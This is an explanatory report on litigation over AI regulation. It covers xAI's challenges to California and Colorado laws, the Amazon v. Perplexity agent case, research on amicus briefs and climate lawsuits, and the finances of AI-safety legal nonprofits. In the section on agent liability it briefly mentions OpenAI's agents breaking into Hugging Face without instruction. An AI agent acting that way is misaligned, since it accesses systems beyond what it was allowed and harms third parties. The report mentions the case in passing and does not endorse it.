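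The Center for Investigative Reporting described the work journalists have to do without disclosure rules. According to IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'*, after the Supreme Court ruled against a California disclosure law for pregnancy centres in 2018, one of the center's reporters spent more than a year tracing contracts and tax filings to document similar clinics in Florida.

### xAI's best argument

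Companies also file briefs in other people's cases to shape precedents. In March 2026, xAI filed its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) to support drug makers that had asked the Supreme Court to review the Ninth Circuit's decision on Oregon's price law. If the Court overturned that decision, California would lose one of its best precedents against xAI.

xAI argued that the lenient tests make sense only when a company has already chosen to speak. An advertiser that says something misleading can hardly complain if the state makes it add a correction. A company that has said nothing about its training data has made no misleading claim to correct. Requiring it to speak is then ordinary compelled speech, and xAI thinks strict scrutiny should apply.

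xAI also claimed that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no clear limit. If a state can demand any fact that might help a buyer, xAI argued, it could make Whole Foods disclose whether its groceries come from sustainable sources, or Goldman Sachs publish the hours its junior bankers work. xAI quoted Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, who had warned in a 2014 case about meat labels that there would be "no end to the information" states could require.

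This is a real problem for California, although Kavanaugh did vote to uphold the meat labels. He thought consumers' curiosity alone was not enough, and relied on the country's long history of requiring labels that show where goods come from. Disclosure of training data has no such history. California therefore needs a stronger interest, which is one reason LASST listed so many. The *Zauderer* conditions also exclude disputed opinions and heavy burdens, but they would not necessarily rule out a factual report on bankers' hours.

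At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the panel still seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. AB 2013 remains in force while the judges decide, and Bernal has paused proceedings in his court. The panel's ruling will concern only the preliminary injunction, so xAI could lose the appeal and still pursue its claims.

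### Colorado's law on discrimination by AI

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026 over a law that goes beyond disclosure. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes companies take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI helps make important decisions, such as whom to hire. xAI called its main terms unconstitutionally vague and objected that Colorado was regulating development in other states. It also argued that the law would force it to alter Grok's training, and so restrict its speech, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

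On 24 April the US Department of Justice asked to intervene on xAI's side, whereas in Musk's suit against OpenAI it had only filed a statement of interest. It claimed that Colorado was forcing AI systems to adopt "discriminatory ideology" and endangering American leadership in AI. Three days later a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

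xAI thus won a pause in 18 days, before any judge had decided whether the law was constitutional. Rashkovich had this sort of problem in mind when he told Transformer that requests for injunctions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". A delay of a year matters more for AI than for most products, because a new generation of models may arrive before the court rules.

The speech argument could also matter more for safety in Colorado than in California. Bernal rejected xAI's claim that AB 2013 was an attempt to influence Grok's answers, because the law only requires the company to disclose what data it used. Colorado's law may require changes to the system itself. If courts accept that requiring such changes restricts a developer's speech, developers could use the same argument against a law requiring them to train models to refuse help with biological weapons. A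 state would have a compelling reason for such a law, but it might have to prove that no narrower rule would work.

The court may never reach that question, because Colorado might replace the text xAI was challenging. By 1 May 2026, a working group convened by the governor had published a revised framework for the law.

### Who answers for an AI agent?

A March 2026 Berkman Klein Center notice credits Tyler Whitmer, the head of LASST, with a recent brief in one of the first lawsuits about AI agents. The case is almost certainly *Amazon v. Perplexity*, because Law360 lists a brief from "Legal Advocates, et al." among the filings on Amazon's request for an injunction.

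Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for hiding when Comet rather than a person was using Amazon's site (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet from Amazon. She found that Perplexity had probably broken the federal anti-hacking statute by entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's (MediaPost, *Watchdogs To Court*).

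On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned her order. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes the decision as the first by an appeals court on how laws against unauthorised computer access apply to AI agents. The judges examined how Comet works. The agent runs in the customer's own browser and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

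They added that the statute covers "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which suggests a person, not a tool. They chose the narrower reading because violating the statute can also be a crime.

The case also involved public interests other than safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had argued that merely providing a tool should not make a company liable (MLex's *EFF, Mozilla, others say Perplexity AI not liable for user access* (2026)). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools (the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026)). The Knight Institute later backed California against xAI. Groups that want more openness from AI developers may therefore oppose a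 rule that makes developers liable for their agents.

The ruling leaves a problem for anyone harmed by an agent that acts on its own. Customers told Comet to go to Amazon, but no customer told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Because the judges limited their decision to the evidence about Comet, a later court could decide that a developer running its own agents is the one accessing other people's computers. It could also decide that nobody met the statute's terms, because an agent is not a person and no employee intended the break-in.

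### Influencing a precedent early

LASST has explained this method most fully in a case about virus research. In *McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance*, people who caught COVID-19 or lost relatives to it sued EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They wanted the court to apply strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm from an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with dynamite, even if they were careful. A New York trial judge dismissed the suit, writing that laboratory accidents are rare and that scientific research does not carry a high risk of injuring people.

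Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) said it filed its brief to stop the judge's broad language from becoming a rule that research can never be abnormally dangerous. It was not trying to revive the plaintiffs' case, but asked the appeals court to leave room for later judges to look at the facts of each project. A law firm worked on the brief for free, and the scientists Marc Lipsitch and Alina Chan and the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos signed as experts. They cited evidence that laboratory accidents are more common than the judge had assumed.

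LASST cared about strict liability because federal rules on enhancing dangerous pathogens mostly apply to government-funded research. For a privately funded laboratory, the threat of a lawsuit may be one of the few reasons to be careful. LASST also said the suit seemed partly motivated by politics and opposition to vaccines, and said that it supports vaccines itself. Encode had faced a similar problem when its brief took Musk's side.

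Disputes over ordinary harms from AI can set precedents for serious ones. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that a company's screening software discriminated against him on behalf of the employers that used it. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue, reasoning that the law does not distinguish between "delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one". LASST cited the ruling in its xAI brief to argue that companies that buy AI systems need to know about the training data. The same reasoning would make it hard for a developer to escape responsibility by handing a dangerous task to software.

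In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida judge refused to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech, which could help a state defend limits on dangerous answers from AI models. But this was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could review it.

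## Has strategic litigation worked in other fields?

Lawsuits in other fields have changed laws, budgets and sometimes behaviour, but rarely without help from legislators, officials or an organised movement. The best quantitative evidence is on amicus briefs, because researchers can compare results across thousands of cases. Evidence on test cases comes mostly from histories of particular campaigns.

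### Do amicus briefs help the side they support?

In the early twentieth century, outsiders filed briefs in about a tenth of the US Supreme Court's cases. In its 2014–15 term they filed nearly 800 briefs, in 98% of its cases, according to figures quoted in *The Amicus Machine* (2023). Some briefs have clearly mattered. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), only the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an amicus, urged the Court to overrule the precedent that let state courts use evidence police had seized illegally, and the Court did so.

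To see whether such cases are typical, Kearney and Merrill, in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (2000), compiled all 6,141 cases that the Court heard between its 1946 and 1995 terms. When nobody filed an amicus brief, the petitioner (the party asking the Court to overturn the ruling below) won 60% of the time. Petitioners won at almost the same rate, on average, when amicus briefs supported them. When briefs supported the respondent, the other side, petitioners won about seven percentage points less often.

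Two law professors suggested that amicus briefs helped respondents more than petitioners because petitioners already tend to have good lawyers. A petitioner needs one just to get a hearing, since the Supreme Court took only about 4% of the cases it was asked to review. Respondents more often have lawyers with little Supreme Court experience, so a good amicus brief can supply what their own lawyers missed.

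They also looked at cases in which every brief supported the same side. The table shows how often the petitioner won, with and without cases involving the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court.

| Briefs filed, all for one side | Petitioner won, all cases | Petitioner won, no Solicitor General |
|---|---|---|
| One for the petitioner | 66% | About 67% |
| Two for the petitioner | 70% | 79% |
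| Three or more for the petitioner | 59% | 68% |
| One for the respondent | 56% | 45% |
| Two for the respondent | 49% | 36% |
| Three or more for the respondent | 56% | 60% |

One or two unopposed briefs were associated with a better result, but larger numbers mostly were not. Kearney and Merrill thought that cases with many briefs might be the famous ones, where the justices already hold strong views. Some of the figures rest on as few as 40 cases.

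The Solicitor General was much more successful than anyone else. Petitioners won about 17 percentage points more often than the baseline when the Solicitor General supported them, and about 26 points less often when the Solicitor General supported the respondent. The ACLU's support was associated with a gain of about six points for petitioners and almost none for respondents.

Kearney and Merrill also found that briefs the justices cited were no more likely to support the winning side than other briefs, so citations are a poor measure of influence.

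The main problem with all these figures is that briefs are not filed at random. An organisation may prefer cases it expects to win, to look effective to its members. A strong argument may also attract supporters and then win on its own merits. When Kearney and Merrill controlled separately for the Solicitor General, the ACLU, the states and the main US trade union federation, the advantage from one or two unopposed briefs was no longer statistically significant.

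In 1993, the political scientists Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan matched 132 pairs of Supreme Court cases from the same term, with similar parties and the same kind of issue. In one case of each pair, interest groups had filed briefs for only one side, and in the other nobody had filed for either. The supported parties did no better than their counterparts in the paired cases. But the issue categories were so broad that one covered every case about "judicial power", so the paired cases may have had little in common.

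Later work has mostly found that briefs help. In *Friends of the Court* (2004), Paul Collins noted that earlier researchers had rarely asked why briefs would matter. He compared the number of briefs on each side with the number of groups behind them, and concluded that briefs work more by giving the justices information than by showing how many groups care. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) reported that well-connected groups had more influence when the two sides had about the same number of briefs. These studies control for more differences between cases than earlier work did, but they can't rule out that better cases attract better support.

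Briefs may have a clearer effect on which cases the Supreme Court hears. Gregory Caldeira and John Wright found in 1988 that the Court was much more likely to take a case if outsiders had filed briefs about whether it should. Even briefs against taking the case raised the odds, probably because they showed that the dispute was important. A group that wants to protect a favourable ruling might therefore do better not to file a brief at that stage.

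There is much less research on lower courts. Black (2018) found that in the federal courts of appeals, the amount of information in the briefs mattered more than the type of group that filed them. In a 1995 study of the supreme courts of Georgia, North Carolina and South Carolina, Songer and Ashlyn Kuersten found that amicus support was associated with an increase of up to 30% in a party's success. None of these studies covers trial courts, where Encode filed. Trial judges weigh evidence and witnesses as well as legal arguments, so Supreme Court results may not apply to them.

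### Can courts produce social change?

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that American courts can almost never produce significant social reform by themselves. Judges are limited to rights they can find in existing law, they rarely stray far from what the elected branches will accept, and they depend on others to carry out their orders.

His best-known example is school segregation. In 1954 the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Ten years later, only about 1% of Black children in the South went to school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which allowed the government to withhold federal money from segregated schools, and in 1965 it greatly increased the money available. By the 1972–73 school year, more than 90% of Black children in the South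 went to school with white children.

Rosenberg accepted that rulings can work under favourable conditions. The border states resisted *Brown* less than the Deep South did, and more than half of their Black pupils attended mixed schools by 1964. After *Roe v. Wade* (1973), many hospitals refused to perform abortions, but private clinics had a financial reason to open. He thought that without such conditions, litigation could act as "fly-paper", drawing reformers' money and effort away from politics.

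The gap between *Brown* and actual desegregation is good evidence that a ruling is not enough, but weaker evidence that the ruling was unnecessary, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without it. Rosenberg looked for indirect effects in newspaper coverage and opinion polls and found few. A ruling can also help by giving activists confidence or a legal argument, and those effects are harder to measure.

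Michael McCann, also a political scientist, looked for effects of that kind in *Rights at Work* (1994), a study of campaigns to raise pay in jobs done mainly by women. A union sued Washington State and won in 1983, but an appeals court reversed the decision two years later. By then the union had used the case to recruit supporters, get press coverage and bargain with the state, which still agreed to a settlement worth about $100 million. The settlement is a matter of record, but McCann relied heavily on interviews with activists, who may overrate a campaign they spent years on.

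In *Winning Through Losing* (2011), law professor Douglas NeJaime used examples from the gay rights movement and the Christian right to argue that losing a case can help a movement raise money and convince supporters that they are under threat. It can also help advocates persuade a legislature that only a new law will solve the problem.

In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, represented homeowners whose city wanted to take their houses for private development. The homeowners lost in the Supreme Court, but the public was so angry that more than 40 states changed their laws on taking property. The law professor Ilya Somin later found that many of the new laws gave owners little real protection.

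NeJaime's examples show that a loss can help, but not how often it does. Researchers are more likely to write about defeats that led to something than about defeats that only left a movement with a bad precedent. Victories can also backfire. In 1993 Hawaii's supreme court cast serious doubt on the state's ban on same-sex marriage. Congress responded in 1996 with a law denying federal recognition to such marriages, and Hawaii's voters amended the state constitution in 1998. The Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, so a researcher's assessment of the early lawsuits depends partly on when the study ends.

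Rosenberg and his critics disagree less than it seems. He asked whether rulings improved people's lives directly, while McCann and NeJaime asked whether lawsuits strengthened the movements that brought them. Both sides found that much of the change came from organised politics. Neither compared what a movement gained from a lawsuit with what it could have gained by spending the same money on lobbying or organising.

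### The record of climate litigation

Climate change has produced the fullest modern record of strategic litigation. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, an annual survey from the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, counted more than 3,600 cases in 62 countries by the end of 2025, including 2,078 in the United States (Setzer and Higham, 2026). Around 12% of the cases filed in 2025 aimed to obstruct climate policy.

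Since 2015, national highest courts have decided 215 climate cases against governments, and more than half of those decisions favoured climate action. Plaintiffs won only 18 of the 49 cases (37%) that challenged a government's climate policy as a whole. These shares don't give the odds for a new lawsuit, since most disputes never reach a country's highest court and advocates can often choose where to sue.

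The best-known victory is *Urgenda*, which a Dutch environmental foundation and about 900 citizens brought against the Netherlands. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had been heading for a cut of 17% at most. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

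The government brought forward the closure of a coal plant in Amsterdam, and emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level. The pandemic and a mild winter also reduced energy use that year, and emissions rose again in 2021. The court order therefore probably caused some of the reduction, but it can't be credited with all of it.

Twenty-one young people sued the US federal government in *Juliana v. United States* in 2015, claiming a constitutional right to a climate system capable of sustaining human life. They asked the court to order a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit accepted that some of them had suffered real injuries and that federal policy had contributed, but it ordered the case dismissed, by two votes to one, because designing and supervising such a plan was beyond a court's power. The plaintiffs tried to continue with a narrower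 claim, but the Ninth Circuit ended the case in 2024 and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2025.

*Held v. Montana* (2023) went better. Sixteen young people challenged a state law that barred officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews, arguing that it violated their right under Montana's constitution to a "clean and healthful environment". They won at trial, and the state's supreme court upheld the ruling in December 2024. The judge had earlier refused to consider ordering a statewide plan to cut emissions, so the plaintiffs only got the law struck down. In 2025 the legislature passed new laws that limited how officials could use emissions reviews.

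Suits against companies have achieved less. Plaintiffs have filed at least 43 cases seeking damages for a company's contribution to climate change, and at least 25 seeking to change a company's overall emissions policy. Setzer and Higham report that courts have become more willing to hear such claims, but none has yet led to damages or an order to change behaviour. A Dutch court did order Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45%, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2024.

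Lawsuits over individual projects have had more visible effects. In *Finch v. Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that a council should have considered the emissions from burning a well's oil before approving the well. Drilling stopped, and developers abandoned a planned coal mine elsewhere in England. But the ruling raised the question of whether wind and nuclear projects need equally broad assessments, and a government review has proposed exempting low-carbon electricity.

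Investors seem to take climate cases seriously. Misato Sato and colleagues (2024), including Setzer and Higham, examined 108 lawsuits against companies listed in the United States and Europe. On average, a new case or an unfavourable ruling reduced a company's value by 0.41% relative to the expected movement of its shares. For the largest fossil fuel and cement producers, the fall was 0.57% after a filing and 1.5% after an unfavourable ruling. These losses are small next to Bayer's after the first Roundup verdict, but 1.5% of a large oil company's value can be billions of dollars.

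A fall in share price shows that investors expect a cost, but it doesn't show that the company has cut its emissions. Emissions could also change because of fuel prices, elections or new technology. Giuseppe Naglieri, who reviews this research in the Grantham survey, writes that the field cannot yet offer "confident, comprehensive answers" about when climate litigation leads to real-world change.

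### Which conditions make success more likely?

Of the conditions for success, **a specific statute or constitutional right** has the broadest support. Plaintiffs have won more than 65% of decided cases about misleading climate claims, which often rely on ordinary consumer or advertising law. Setzer and Higham also link the high success rate in South and Southeast Asia to environmental rights in national constitutions. The engineered-bacteria case fits the pattern too. These comparisons don't separate the effect of clear law from that of sympathetic judges, but they cover many courts and kinds of case.

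There is strong evidence that US federal courts require a remedy they can enforce, but weaker evidence about which remedies change conduct. The nonprofit law firm Our Children's Trust represented young people in both *Juliana* and *Held*, and had evidence of harm from climate change in both. In *Held*, it could ask a Montana judge to strike down one law, while in *Juliana* it needed a federal judge to oversee national energy policy. The comparison is imperfect because *Held* was also in state court and relied on a more favorable constitutional text. *Urgenda* shows that a court can make an ambitious order workable by setting an emissions target and a deadline and letting the government choose how to meet them.

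**An identifiable injury.** Plaintiffs in US federal courts must show an injury, but *Juliana* shows that doing so doesn't guarantee success. Other courts are more flexible about who can sue. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in a case brought by an association of older women, but rejected the claims of individual women in the same case. Injury seems to matter more when plaintiffs want damages. In February 2026 a Brazilian court ordered a man to restore about 145 hectares of illegally cleared rainforest and pay about $423,000 for the carbon released. The judge could calculate that sum because one person had cleared a measured area. The evidence that an identifiable injury helps is therefore good for damages claims and mixed for cases about government policy.

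**Allied campaigning.** Historians and political scientists describe this condition most often, but it is the hardest to test. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled in August 2024 that the country's climate law unfairly left future generations to make most of the emissions cuts, because it set no targets for 2031 to 2049. Legislators missed the court's February 2026 deadline for adding them. Campaigners kept up the pressure, and the government meanwhile set a target of cutting emissions 53–61% below 2018 levels by 2035. Youn Sejong, a lawyer for the young plaintiffs and so not a neutral source, thinks the target would have been weaker without the ruling.

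New York had a clearer law and a more direct court order, but they have achieved less. The state's 2019 climate statute required regulations by January 2024, and after environmental groups sued, a court set a new deadline of February 2026. The state appealed, which put the order on hold, and Governor Kathy Hochul began lobbying to soften the statute's targets. Strong legal grounds evidently don't replace political support, but two cases aren't enough to show how much campaigning adds. Researchers would need to compare similar lawsuits with and without a movement behind them, which is difficult because successful movements usually support their lawsuits.

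## Who does this work, what does it involve and what does it cost?

In the United States, a few small nonprofits do most of the court work on catastrophic AI risk, with help from law professors and private firms. They can usually afford to file amicus briefs, but a lawsuit that goes to trial could cost more than some of them raise in a year. The nonprofits increasingly work with consumer and child-safety groups, some of which are much older and have more experience representing injured people.

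### The organisations and their lawyers

LASST works on risks from AI and biotechnology, and it concentrates on the courts more than the other safety groups do. Tyler Whitmer founded it in 2024. He had spent more than 15 years at Quinn Emanuel, a large commercial litigation firm, according to the Berkman Klein Center. Its senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, came from the Federal Trade Commission's Technology Enforcement Division, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ben Rashkovich*. LASST also runs a fund that pays legal costs for insiders who report AI safety problems, and its lawyers give them free, confidential advice. AIWI's *LASST*, a page for potential whistleblowers, explains who can apply. Insiders are valuable to LASST because it usually can't compel a company to hand over documents.

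Encode works mostly on legislation. Sneha Revanur started it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose the use of algorithms in California's bail system, and it later took up catastrophic risk. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser launched the Alliance for Secure AI in 2025, and it was concerned with advanced AI from the start. It mainly runs public campaigns, so it needs outside lawyers for its part in the suit to freeze frontier development.

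The consumer and child-safety groups worked on other problems before AI. Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, has a litigation group whose lawyers have argued dozens of cases in the Supreme Court. The Center for Humane Technology first worked on how social media affects attention and mental health, and now helps launch suits over chatbots. Tech Justice Law represents families directly. Its *Ensuring AI Safety* describes how it filed the first wrongful death case against a chatbot company, Character.AI, in 2024. In May 2026, the group sued OpenAI on behalf of parents whose son died of an overdose after consulting ChatGPT. A Yale Law School project and a private firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, also worked on that case.

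Unlike most safety groups, these groups represent clients who have been harmed. But a lawyer has to put the client's wishes ahead of the cause, so if a bereaved family wants to accept a settlement, its lawyers can't turn it down just to seek a precedent. The Character.AI case, for example, was settled before any appeal.

Private plaintiffs' firms usually charge nothing in advance and take a share of any damages, often a third or more. One such firm, Edelson, advertises that it filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. This arrangement works for a family seeking compensation, but not for the suit to freeze AI development, which asks for no damages.

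Law professors contribute expertise and sometimes act as counsel. Lawrence Lessig and Eugene Volokh did both for OpenAI's former employees. Other professors only sign briefs, which takes much less time.

### How LASST made its xAI brief

LASST tracks AI and biosafety cases to find ones where a brief could influence a ruling, according to its donation page. Following a case is cheap because most federal filings are online for ten cents a page, but someone has to recognise early which disputes will matter. In *xAI v. Bonta*, where LASST filed a brief, nothing in xAI's complaint was about catastrophic risk.

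The next step is to choose a question that the judges must answer and that will come up again. LASST chose the First Amendment test for laws that require companies to disclose facts. It filed in the Ninth Circuit, where a published ruling would bind federal trial courts in nine western states.

LASST had only a week to file after California's main brief, so it had to do most of its drafting before it could read what the state had written. Lawyers in this position often ask the party's lawyers what they plan to argue, which the rules allow.

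LASST also had to recruit signatories. Its press release describes a 29-member coalition that included child safety advocates, entertainment trade associations and First Amendment scholars. The scholars were probably the most useful to California, because xAI was presenting the law as an attack on free speech. A large coalition limits what a brief can say, though, because every member has to accept the text. A brief about AI causing human extinction would probably have attracted fewer signatories.

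A lawyer can file only in a court that has admitted them. The Ninth Circuit admits lawyers in good standing from any state, so a group based in New York can file there itself. Federal trial courts are often stricter. The federal trial court in Northern California, where Musk sued, requires a visiting lawyer to work with a member of its bar, so the former employees needed Volokh.

The last step before filing is to get the parties' consent, as LASST did, or the court's permission. A judge can refuse permission after a group has done all the work, as happened to the former employees.

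LASST issued its press release the day after it filed, with a headline about the public's "right to know" what is in training data. That is easier for a reporter to explain than levels of First Amendment review. Publicity also helps with donors and legislators, whatever the judges decide.

### Records requests and company filings

LASST also does research that can support a later case. It sends requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws, which require government agencies to release documents unless an exemption applies. These laws don't cover a private company's own files, but they can cover emails and reports it sends to agencies. Agencies often take months to answer and can withhold trade secrets. A requester can sue, and may recover legal fees if the suit prompts the agency to release the records.

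Company filings are quicker to get. LASST learned from Nevada's records that xAI had lost its benefit corporation status, and says xAI had told at least one court otherwise. Anyone can order such records from a state for a small fee. They show a company's legal form and sometimes its voting rules, but almost nothing about how it builds or tests models.

### What a brief and a lawsuit cost

LASST reported revenue of $756,000 and assets of $668,000 in its tax filing for 2024, according to Lucido's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and*, a page compiled from nonprofits' tax data. It paid only one of its three officers, who received $30,000. Lucido lists LASST's expenses as zero, which must be a gap in the data, since the officer's pay was an expense. If LASST owed nothing at the end of the year, the difference between its revenue and assets suggests it spent about $88,000.

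Some of the money comes from people who fund AI safety research. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants that the fund's evaluators recommended Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, make. They recommended $150,000 for LASST, a third of it conditional on matching donations from others, along with $516,000 for Encode and $468,000 for the Center for Humane Technology. LASST's share was less than half of one per cent of the $34.3 million round. Encode and the Center do a lot besides litigation, so the list doesn't show how much the fund spends on court work.

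US tax law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying, but briefs and lawsuits don't count towards the limit. A donor who wants to affect AI policy may therefore find litigation easier to fund than a campaign for a bill.

Amicus briefs have no standard price. The federal appeals courts charge nothing to file one, so the cost is almost all lawyers' time. LASST's job notice *Lawyer* (2026) lists a salary of $150,000 to $180,000 a year. If a brief takes one such lawyer a month, it costs about $12,500 to $15,000 in salary. A firm that spent 100 hours on the same brief at $800 an hour would bill $80,000. Firms often do this work for free, as one did on LASST's brief about virus research.

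A full case costs far more. In 2013, the National Center for State Courts estimated that a typical contract dispute cost each side about $91,000 in legal fees and expenses if it went through trial. A suit against five of the world's largest AI developers would involve many more documents and experts, and the defendants could pay for as many lawyers as they wanted. Even three lawyers on LASST's pay scale, working full time for two years, would cost about $1 million in salaries, which is more than LASST's total revenue for 2024.

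### Can the winner recover its legal fees?

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. California's Unfair Competition Law doesn't change that, but a separate state statute lets a court make the loser pay the winner's legal fees if the suit enforced an important public right, brought a significant benefit to the public and would otherwise have been too expensive for the plaintiff. Judges multiply the hours worked by a reasonable hourly rate, and can raise the total if the case was risky. Lawyers who charged their client nothing can still recover fees.

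In 2004, in a case about trucks sold with an exaggerated towing capacity, the California Supreme Court confirmed that plaintiffs can recover fees without a judgment if their suit caused the defendant to change its conduct. The suit must have had merit, and the plaintiffs must have tried to settle before suing. The nonprofits could therefore ask for fees if AI companies accepted limits voluntarily, but they would have to show that their suit was the cause. That could be difficult when attorneys general are asking for similar limits.

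Legal fees are harder to recover under federal law. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that drivers who won a preliminary injunction against a Virginia law could not recover fees under the civil rights statute, because the state repealed the law before a final ruling. Companies can use that statute too, so a state that loses a First Amendment case to an AI developer may have to pay the developer's legal fees. But under *Lackey*, xAI probably couldn't recover fees from Colorado if the state replaced its law before a final judgment.

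The losing side in the nonprofits' suit would usually owe only court costs, such as the price of deposition transcripts. The main exception is the anti-SLAPP law, under which a defendant who wins early dismissal is entitled to legal fees. An amicus faces little of this risk but can't recover anything.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

During Musk's lawsuit, advocates also had to pay lawyers to answer OpenAI's demands for documents. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that at least seven nonprofits had said by October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed them. They were Encode, LASST, the Midas Project (which monitors AI companies), the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns on risks from advanced technology), the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI also subpoenaed at least three people: Nathan Calvin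 of Encode, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president.

Most of the subpoenaed groups were not involved in the case. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said they had campaigned against the restructuring and might have had Musk's backing.

Calvin's subpoena contained nine requests, which thezvi reprinted from Kwon's own post. Six concerned Musk, Meta or bids for OpenAI. The other three asked for:

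- the name of everyone who had funded Encode, with the amount and date of each contribution;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, or any change to them;
- all documents and communications about SB 53, which Encode was then supporting.

OpenAI reportedly also asked LASST about SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have blocked the restructuring.

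OpenAI had a plausible reason for asking about Musk. It had accused him in counterclaims of interfering with its business, and evidence that he had secretly organised its critics might have supported them. But some of its suspicions were weak. The Decoder reports that OpenAI linked the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity to Musk partly because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners, an elderly couple, said they had named it after the street's old name.

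The question about funders has more substance. One of OpenAI's lawyers wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in the company's competitors. Tallinn led an early funding round for Anthropic in 2021, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that he make grants to Encode and LASST. That doesn't show that he influenced their work, and the fund publishes its recommendations, so OpenAI could learn about them without a subpoena. These funding ties also affect how to read some of the criticism of OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter and called the request about SB 53 "insane", was one of three evaluators on the track that recommended $504,000 of Encode's grant.

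The requests about SB 53 and OpenAI's own governance are hard to justify. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, told Field it was "really hard" to see how even the question of whether Musk had funded the groups was relevant. Kwon said asking for "all" documents was standard, because the lawyers on each side then negotiate a narrower list. That is common in business litigation, but negotiating costs money, and the Midas Project had one employee and brought in less than $75,000 in a year.

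People outside a case can object to a subpoena in writing, and the party that sent it then has to ask a judge to enforce it. The First Amendment also gives advocacy groups some protection. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to make the NAACP give Alabama its membership list, and the Ninth Circuit has since protected some internal campaign messages. Encode objected and handed over nothing. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that OpenAI didn't reply. Kwon later said that discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

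A magistrate judge first allowed OpenAI to ask about Musk's bid, but the court said in August 2025 that it was reconsidering after "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI wanted. On 29 August, the judge postponed further discovery on the bid and on any role Meta had played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). Calvin described this as the judge chastising OpenAI, but it was not a finding that the subpoenas to nonprofits were improper. OpenAI served another subpoena, on the Future of Life Institute, on 2 October.

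Groups that handed over nothing still faced burdens. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston could not get legal insurance afterwards, and at least one insurer cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He also had to protect confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, which his group had used in a report on the company.

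The subpoenas didn't stop the best-known recipients. Encode and LASST both took part in the xAI brief the following year, and Whitmer is one of the lawyers in the suit to freeze AI development. But nobody knows how many critics the subpoenas deterred, because a group that decided to keep quiet would have had little reason to announce it. Some of OpenAI's own staff criticized the subpoenas, including its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

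### Skills and jobs

In January 2026, LASST advertised for a lawyer with a degree from "a top law school", a licence in at least one state and three years of litigation or other court experience. It preferred but didn't require experience representing plaintiffs or working on AI or biosecurity. The lawyer would plan cases, oversee briefs, file records requests, speak to journalists and work with scientists. Applicants had to send two writing samples, at least one of them legal analysis.

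In its job notice, LASST offered flexible hours, remote work and good pay for a nonprofit. The pay was below what large firms offer, as the biggest New York firms were paying new graduates $225,000 in 2025, before bonuses.

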